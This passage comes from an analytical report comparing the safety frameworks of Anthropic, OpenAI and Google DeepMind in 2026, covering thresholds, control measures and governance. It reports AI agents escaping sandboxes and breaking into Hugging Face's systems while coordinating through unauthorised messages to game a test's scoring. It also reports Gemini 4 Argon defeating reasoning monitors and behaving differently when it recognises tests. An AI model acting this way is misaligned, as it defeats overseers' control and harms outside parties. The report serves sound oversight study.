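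If the argument about honesty is right, Anthropic should have been quicker to declare a threshold met once less was at stake, and its November declaration is some evidence on this. Anthropic did make the declaration just before its shares began trading, when the news might have alarmed investors. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic made its announcement almost four months after that date, and five days after METR published its findings. The old incentive may therefore not have been the only reason for caution, since it is also hard to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold.

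Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. As part of a plan for legislation, he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, so here too Anthropic does less alone than it recommends for everyone. Amodei acknowledged that voluntary commitments by individual companies were not enough.

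## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: capability levels and the first model rated Critical

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy, and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. Version 2 still contains one condition for stopping development, though Anthropic has since dropped most of its own. If a model reaches Critical, the higher of the framework's two danger levels, OpenAI promises to stop development until it has specified safeguards for that level.

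On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. It used the definition from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, although it was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in May, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for new legal requirements.

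### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks an ability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
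3. **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale in the definition.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

Three areas meet all five criteria and are Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

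OpenAI also studies five other areas, called Research Categories, for which it does not set High and Critical thresholds. They are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction), sandbagging (performing differently in safety tests than in real use), autonomous replication (which includes resisting shutdown), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

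### High and Critical

A model is rated High in a Tracked Category if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic technical training to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without people |
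| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

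The last cell sets a much higher bar than Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which a doubling of the rate of progress can meet.

If a model is rated High in any of the three categories, OpenAI requires strong security while it develops the model. For biological and chemical weapons and for cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. The table lists safeguards against misalignment only for cybersecurity, where they are required for "large-scale internal deployment", a term OpenAI does not define. A model rated High only in self-improvement needs just the security controls.

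At Critical, safeguards must also reduce the risk sufficiently during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so its instruction for all three categories was to halt further development until it had. It said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

This promise is stricter than anything in Anthropic's current policy, but OpenAI controls when the halt ends. The company writes the Critical standard itself, and version 2 sets no minimum requirements for the standard and does not require outside approval.

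### From test results to a decision

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests. Each has a score, chosen in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, even with thorough elicitation. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews this report. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or tests by outside experts. A Safeguards Report then describes how the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, which safeguards address each possibility, how well they work and how much risk remains. After reading it, the group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

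The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He also appoints the group's members and may decide without consulting them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Nearly every step involves judgement. The test scores inform the group's conclusion about a threshold but do not determine it. OpenAI then asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it does not define that phrase with a probability or any other figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. Without a figure, an outsider can hardly show that OpenAI has fallen short, though any figure might have been arbitrary because there is no consensus on acceptable risk.

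### What changed from the first version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version, covered catastrophic risk, which it defined by the same amount of economic damage as Version 2 or by severe harm to "many individuals". Version 2 changed "many" to thousands.

The first version had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI removed Low and Medium because they had played no part in its operations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that these two levels could be called non-functional, but argues that they helped people compare models and think about how dangerous each one was.

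OpenAI also split the old category of model autonomy into self-improvement, which it tracks, and long-range autonomy and replication, which it only researches. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories as well, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit the new criteria and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. The company still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations, but the framework no longer has a capability threshold for persuasion that could delay a release.

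OpenAI also changed how it checks its safeguards. It used to repeat the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, but it now calls that approach flawed and examines each safeguard separately. This is an improvement, because a model that refuses the questions in a standard test may still answer a determined attacker.

### How the framework treats misalignment

No Tracked Category covers misalignment itself, but two relate to it. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because research could accelerate until people can no longer control the system. In cybersecurity, it worries that a model able to act alone for long periods could bypass OpenAI's restrictions and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk.

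Deceiving overseers, sabotaging safeguards and underperforming in tests are all Research Categories, partly because the second criterion requires OpenAI to be able to measure a risk before tracking it. This is practical, since a threshold that nobody can test is of little use. But it means that OpenAI makes its weakest commitments about the behaviour that would be hardest to detect.

It is also not entirely clear when safeguards against misalignment are required. In the cybersecurity row, OpenAI says the danger from the model itself arises in combination with long-range autonomy, but it states the requirement without that condition. Elsewhere it lists a broader "potential response" to long-range autonomy, which is a safeguards report on misalignment for any model rated High or Critical in any Tracked Category.

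An appendix lists five claims OpenAI could make about a possibly misaligned model. The last column compares them with the kinds of safety argument that Shah and colleagues distinguish.

| Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harmful task alone | Inability |
| Value alignment | It applies human values in new situations and shows very few signs of deception | Alignment |
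| Instruction alignment | It follows even vague instructions, and those instructions rule out severe harm | Alignment |
| System oversight | AI and human reviewers detect and prevent harmful actions | Control |
| System architecture | It lacks the access or permissions that it would need to cause harm | Control |

OpenAI suggests evidence for each claim. For oversight, testers could run a control evaluation to measure how often the monitors catch a deliberately hostile model. For value alignment, they could search for situations where the model does something harmful and review reports from earlier deployments.

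The company must address every plausible route to severe harm with "one or more" of these claims. It could therefore rely on alignment alone or on control alone, and if it uses both, the framework does not require it to check whether they would fail together. The company also describes the list as illustrative, so the safeguards for a particular model may differ.

### The cybersecurity category, from High to Critical

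OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag hacking contests had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* lists the planned protections as access and network controls, training against harmful requests, systems to detect and block unsafe activity, and testing by outside specialists.

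In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards with each launch since then, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, uses automatic classifiers to screen for misuse, and investigates suspicious activity afterwards. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse.

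On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the weights. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training, so that security staff could interrupt risky activity.

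OpenAI took these steps before it had confirmed the rating. Version 2 requires additional safeguards for models that the company forecasts will reach Critical, as well as for those that already have.

**Critical, 1 September.** Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra, scored perfectly on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

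OpenAI decided that, both during development and before release, its safeguards had to prevent malicious users from carrying out such attacks and had to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own.

The company trained Astra to refuse more reliably to assist with misuse. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which is one reason OpenAI kept the classifiers and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to advanced cybersecurity functions, followed by defenders in Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's programme for security professionals.

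OpenAI relied on both alignment and control to guard against misalignment. It tested the models' alignment with a decoy based on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. As a second layer, OpenAI added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may wrongly interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

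It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. A strict reader would say that all further development should have stopped until OpenAI had a Critical standard, while a more lenient one would note that the company set new requirements before resuming the largest run. But *Path to Astra* describes what the safeguards must achieve without giving a measurable standard for success, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what ended the halt.

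**GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November.** OpenAI trained this version of Astra for security work. It is also rated Critical, whereas GPT-5.6 Cyber was rated High. CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. OpenAI first released it to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised attack testing, and planned to extend it to all approved customers in that tier within weeks.

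A model that refused to write attacks would be useless to these customers, so OpenAI's safeguards against misuse relied more on knowing who the customers were. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) lists additional identity and account-security requirements, and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that high-risk tools accept connections only from approved network addresses. OpenAI also applied targeted oversight to critical infrastructure and monitored the model for actions outside a customer's authorisation.

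In a decoy test without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left a forbidden target alone 99.93 per cent of the time, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, so failures fell from about one in 18 to about one in 1,400. However, GPT-6 Cyber's training had included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. If the decoy test resembled that simulation, the model may have learned to handle this situation rather than to respect limits in general.

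Containment also becomes less dependable at this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models escaped isolated environments. OpenAI used the findings to repair software and tighten network restrictions. The tests also show that the claim that "system architecture" will contain a model is weaker when the model is very good at finding flaws in that architecture.

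According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers say that the limits on access to Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Critics fear that this clause makes the least careful company's safeguards the standard for everyone. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) cites the clause as support for the view that developers will race to the bottom on safety without outside regulation.

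OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses this concern with four conditions. The company would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

A sensible argument for the clause, as it applies to misuse, is that OpenAI's refusals prevent little harm if anyone can get the same dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model. The conditions would stop the company from lowering its safeguards secretly or all the way to the rival's level. But they set no minimum for how far above that level the safeguards must stay, and the more harm the rival's model already makes possible, the easier it is to argue that a second model adds little.

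The argument does not apply to misalignment, because a misaligned model inside OpenAI is no less dangerous when a rival is careless. Yet the clause covers safeguards in a whole capability area without distinguishing between the two risks.

Rivals can also affect a decision even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not promise to disclose how much weight this carries in a particular case. For Astra, it justified the release by its own safeguards and did not invoke the clause.

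### Does the framework guarantee anything?

Coggins and colleagues argue more broadly that version 2 does not guarantee any measure to reduce risk. They analyze the framework using affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible, easy or difficult for its users. For each provision, they ask whether it demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action, and for whom. A demand is the strongest of these because nobody can work around it.

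The paper reaches three conclusions. First, OpenAI requests evaluation of only a small minority of risks and requires evaluation of none. Of 24 kinds of AI risk listed in academic literature, the framework gives low priority to evaluating 21. Second, by removing the Medium level, OpenAI encourages the release of models that would have been rated Medium without additional safeguards. Third, the chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or bypass the group, while the board's power to intervene is only a request.

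OpenAI gives its reasons on these points in the framework itself, which predates the paper by five months. It describes the framework as one part of a larger set of safety measures, deliberately focused on the most severe harms. It also says its tests up to then had shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were incapable of posing severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. As for the chief executive, employees can report violations and the board can overrule him.

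The first two conclusions are the weaker ones. Many of the 24 risks, such as unfair discrimination, are serious but outside the purpose of a framework for mass-casualty events. The old version also allowed the release of Medium models, so removing the label did not relax a restriction. Part of the argument that the framework requires nothing is that it is only a PDF file, which is equally true of any voluntary policy.

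The conclusion about the chief executive is stronger because it follows from the text. The board is the only check on him that can change a decision, and version 2 says that the board "may" reverse one but does not specify when it must. Coggins and colleagues add that he co-leads the committee that oversees him, but their evidence is the 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which cannot show who led it when they wrote.

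Astra is a useful test of the paper's claim. OpenAI delayed work, strengthened its safeguards and limited access, so a framework without guarantees can still influence what a company does. But OpenAI's leaders also decided how much of the promised halt to carry out, which is the kind of discretion the paper describes.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over its duties, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

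OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added this denial on 18 August. Both accounts say that different people lead the work on different subjects, so the dispute is about whether a team still exists. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) also notes that Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, had recently left the company.

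Disbanding the team would not in itself have violated the framework, since version 2 does not assign it any duties by name. Constantin worries that no single team now has an overview of all the risks and safeguards. This matters especially for a model like Astra, because specialists in biological risk may depend on restrictions that only the cybersecurity specialists know to be vulnerable. Version 2 makes the Safety Advisory Group and the leader of the safety organisation responsible for overseeing the framework as a whole.

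## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: thresholds for misuse and misalignment

Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops the Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times since. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), is dated 17 April and includes a threshold for a model's ability to evade human oversight, which OpenAI studies only as a Research Category. A model can reach this threshold without any tendency to evade oversight. Google DeepMind has changed its treatment of misalignment in every revision.

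### Critical and Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. When it announced version 3.0 in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below the CCLs, for harm that is significant but not severe.

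| Area | Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | TCL | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None stated |
| The same weapons | CCL | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | CCL | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
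| Harmful manipulation | CCL (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| AI research and misalignment | TCL for stealth and situational awareness | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that it might significantly undermine human control | None stated |
| AI research and misalignment | CCL for acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Level 3 |
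| AI research and misalignment | CCL for automation | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for manipulation, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is new.

The security levels follow RAND's scale, except for Level 2+, which is Google DeepMind's own. It adds measures such as background checks and a 24-hour response team to RAND's Level 2, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This higher standard for misuse is one of the two main changes in the new version, according to frontierrisk in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

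Google DeepMind recommends only Level 2+ security for a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, though it accepts that states might want to steal one. Its reasons are that defenders could automate their own work in response and that stronger security would slow innovation. For a model that automates AI research, it recommends Level 4 despite the drawbacks, because a thief with enough computing power could soon use the model to build much more powerful ones.

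Google DeepMind recommends these levels to all frontier developers but doesn't strictly bind itself to them. It can accept weaker security for one of its own models if, for example, other models with similar abilities have the same level of security.

### What would show that a model has reached a threshold

A model reaches the CCL for cyberattacks if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". "Uplift" is the help that attackers get from the model. Google DeepMind measures the additional harm relative to a world without generative AI, so the threshold doesn't rise as other companies release more capable models.

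Most of the evidence comes from early warning evaluations, which are tests based on particular attack scenarios. A scenario might involve a small criminal group that wants to shut down a hospital network but lacks the skill for two stages of the attack. Testers would give the model good tools and plenty of computing power and see whether it could complete those stages. Experts would then judge how many more attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do. Google DeepMind can also use outside evaluations and what it learns from monitoring released models.

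The tests can show what a model can do, but the additional harm it could cause is an estimate. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind puts no figure on "severe". Two experts could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL).

Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk. To avoid missing a critical capability level (CCL) between assessments, it sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines how close the model is to the CCL and plans a response. If the model is far from the CCL and the risk is still acceptable, the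 response may just be to adjust the alert threshold.

For the AI research thresholds, Google DeepMind can also use its own records of how much AI has sped up its work. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into automating AI research than Google does. But a model reaches the acceleration threshold only once it "has been used" to speed up progress, so the threshold gives no advance warning. Anthropic, by contrast, can declare its research threshold met based on what it expects from future models.

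### The test for accepting a risk

After identifying a risk, Google DeepMind assesses the model as if it had no safeguards, adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and decides whether to accept it. A model that has reached no threshold passes automatically. The conditions for other models depend on the threshold and on who will use the model.

| Threshold reached | Condition for external release | Condition for high-risk internal use |
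|---|---|---|
| TCL for weapons | Acceptable remaining risk | None beyond the company's normal controls |
| Any misuse CCL | Acceptable remaining risk, supported by a safety case | None beyond the company's normal controls |
| TCL for stealth | Acceptable remaining risk, or a model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous | The same as for release |
| Either AI research CCL | Acceptable remaining risk, supported by a safety case | The same as for release |

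"High-risk internal use" means that Google's employees use a model in a way that could make a severe threat possible, for example, to automate AI research or build the company's security systems.

None of these conditions applies to further development. Google DeepMind may continue to develop a model that has reached a threshold as long as it considers the security of the weights adequate. Because it can call security adequate when similar models have no better protection, this condition might not stop development either. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical level, but Google DeepMind makes no similar promise.

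When Google DeepMind judges the risk of misuse, it considers whether another company has already released a comparable model with weaker safeguards, because its own release may then add little risk. OpenAI makes a similar argument but, unlike Google DeepMind, promises public disclosure and safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind does not list rivals' models among the factors for judging whether safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. This distinction between misuse and misalignment is sensible, and OpenAI's clause lacks it.

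Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) introduced its conditions for accepting a risk with the words "for example", which made the conditions illustrative. Version 3.1 removed those words but still doesn't define an "acceptable" risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective and that it balances safety with innovation.

### From deceptive alignment to AI research

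Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* had no separate area for misalignment. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research.

Version 2.0, from 4 February 2025, added the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises the company's response as detection and monitoring. Google DeepMind looked for instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to scheme towards a goal, and defined two levels of it. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted by MIT, the company concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither level.

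In version 3.0, from 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind extended this work to misaligned agents that could become difficult to control, including models that might resist attempts to direct them or shut them down. But it called the levels for this risk exploratory and "intended for illustration only". The framework set no conditions for accepting the risk and did not require the company to decide whether it was acceptable, even if a model reached one of the levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, still listed four full risk areas and mentioned misalignment separately as an exploratory approach.

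Version 3.1 made misalignment a full part of the framework by merging it with AI research. The new stealth threshold overlaps heavily with the earlier levels, but a model that reaches it must now undergo regular risk assessments and meet conditions for release. Google DeepMind explains that the ability to do AI research can increase the danger from misalignment as well as from misuse. A misaligned model that writes training code for its successors could pass its faults on to them, and has many more chances to do lasting damage than one that only answers customers' questions.

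The merger also has a drawback. Version 2.0 had two levels of instrumental reasoning, but version 3.1 has only one threshold for stealth, and the thresholds above it are based on AI research ability. If a new model is much better than the last one at evading oversight but no better at research, it crosses no further threshold. Google DeepMind could still notice the change in its regular assessments, but no stricter requirement would automatically apply.

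### Measuring a tendency by an ability

A capability threshold suits misuse because it is easy to imagine someone who wants to do harm, so the main unknown is how much the model could help them. With misalignment, the model's own tendencies are also unknown. A threshold for stealth can flag a model that is able to deceive its overseers but never tries, and miss a less capable model that tries often and gets caught.

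The stealth threshold is more useful as a sign of when a developer can no longer argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing serious harm, since a model above the threshold may be able to get past basic oversight.

The ability is also hard to measure, since a model that is good at stealth may hide that skill during a test. Google DeepMind partly allows for this by saying that a model reaches the threshold when the company "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control, so inconclusive results count towards the threshold.

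Google DeepMind then periodically assesses the risk and may consider the model's alignment, its abilities and the defences against it. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can accept the remaining risk if these safeguards are good enough or if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. At this level, evidence of alignment can therefore be enough without further control measures. At the AI research CCLs, the company has to show that safeguards have reduced the risk, although it counts alignment training as a safeguard.

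### When a model needs a safety case

Google DeepMind requires a safety case for a model that has reached a CCL, but not for one that has reached only a TCL. For a misuse CCL, it requires the safety case only before external release, because the company considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection against misuse by employees. For an AI research CCL, it requires a safety case before external release and before any high-risk internal use.

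Version 3.0 applied its condition for internal use to "large scale" deployments, and version 3.1 changed the wording to "high-risk" deployments. The new wording is better suited to addressing misalignment, since a single agent that can edit the company's security systems may be more dangerous than thousands that summarise documents.

The timing of assessments is less satisfactory. Google DeepMind commits to a full capability assessment before a model's first external deployment, but staff may start using the model for AI research long before that. The company may learn earlier that a model has reached a CCL, because it also checks models during development and can use its records of research progress. But it does not commit to a full assessment before high-risk internal use begins.

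A body that Google DeepMind calls "the appropriate governance function" reviews the safety case when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind does not identify this body or its members. The body can also allow a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without a full capability assessment.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first limited it to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Google planned to offer Argon next to paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan, and then more widely.

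Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails. This access is consistent with a framework that relies on normal company controls against misuse by employees, but it does not address misalignment.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. Its main conclusion, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is that Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching three thresholds: the CCL for cyberattacks, the CCL for weapons (because of its biological knowledge) and the TCL for stealth. Google also tested Argon for harmful manipulation, but that threshold is not among the three.

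The cybersecurity finding continues a trend. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google's earlier conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Anthropic's announcement a few weeks later was about future models and a differently defined threshold, so it doesn't contradict Google's finding.

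Google decided that Argon was safe to use with new safeguards. But its phrase "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" a threshold is vague. It could describe a model that has reached a CCL or one that is close, and the framework requires a safety case only for a model that has reached the CCL. Thezvi also calls the report's table of thresholds sloppy and confusing.

Google relies mainly on alignment to prevent misalignment, with control as a second line of defence. Shah and colleagues put their two levels of defence in the same order. Monitors check both Argon's actions and its written reasoning, and they can alert a response team. Google considers monitoring the reasoning one of its most effective techniques. To keep it effective, the company avoids training models directly against the monitors, as Shah and colleagues advised.

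Thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. This drop in performance offers some protection against elaborate sabotage, which would presumably require a lot of reasoning, but less against simple harmful acts.

The evidence about Argon's tendencies is also hard to interpret, because Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. thezvi quotes a passage of reasoning in which Argon rejected hijacking a compiler because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but a model that reasons this way might choose differently if it believed nobody would find out. This difficulty matters for the stealth threshold, where Google DeepMind can accept a risk on the grounds that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

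### Who checks the company

The governance section of version 3.1 is a single paragraph. Google DeepMind describes its internal structure as comprehensive and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating concerns, but it names no committee or officer. Readers cannot tell whether the people who approve a safety case are independent of those who want to release the model. OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive a great deal of power, but it at least makes explicit both that power and the board's ability to reverse his decisions.

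Google DeepMind reviews the framework and its own compliance at least once a year, and corporate governance bodies examine the result. Unlike Anthropic, it does not promise an outside check of whether it has followed its procedures. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments, which is weaker than a promise to notify them. The company itself decides whether the risk is serious enough.

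Google's reporting has drawn criticism. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits. Google had promised to publish such information at the Seoul summit a year earlier. A spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

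That August, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Fortune (2025). They also objected that the eventual model card gave no substantive detail about outside evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments. It said the institute and other outside testers had examined its models, including Gemini 2.5, but did not explain why the public had to wait for the results.

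Google disclosed much more about Argon. The safety report is 217 pages long and includes new assessments of automated AI research, loss of control and the model's alignment. Google explained that rapidly advancing capabilities require more transparency and accountability to the public. The report has a section on independent external testing for each of the three misuse areas, but its assessment of the stealth and AI research thresholds has no such section, although outsiders' views would be especially useful there.

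More disclosure does not necessarily make the company's decisions easier to check. The blogger Thezvi found many scores impossible to interpret and complained that Google kept changing which earlier model it compared Argon with so that Argon always came out ahead. Thezvi also worries that Google, like its competitors, increasingly relies on "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and forms an overall view. Thezvi thinks that the leading companies' decisions have seemed reasonable so far, but that this method works only if a company has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its own rules.

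## OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident: alignment, monitoring and containment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test involved no customers or product launch, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework barely covered such situations because most of its requirements applied at release.

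Over the next four months, OpenAI paused training twice, rebuilt parts of its research systems and introduced written safety arguments for training runs. It also described how much it relies on alignment and on control at each stage of a model's development.

### What failed in July

About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*, which draws on OpenAI's incident report of 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, found that the agents had exchanged thousands of unauthorised messages to plan the attack. METR concluded from its own investigation that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This was misalignment rather than misuse, since the agents pursued their assigned task by means that OpenAI did not intend.

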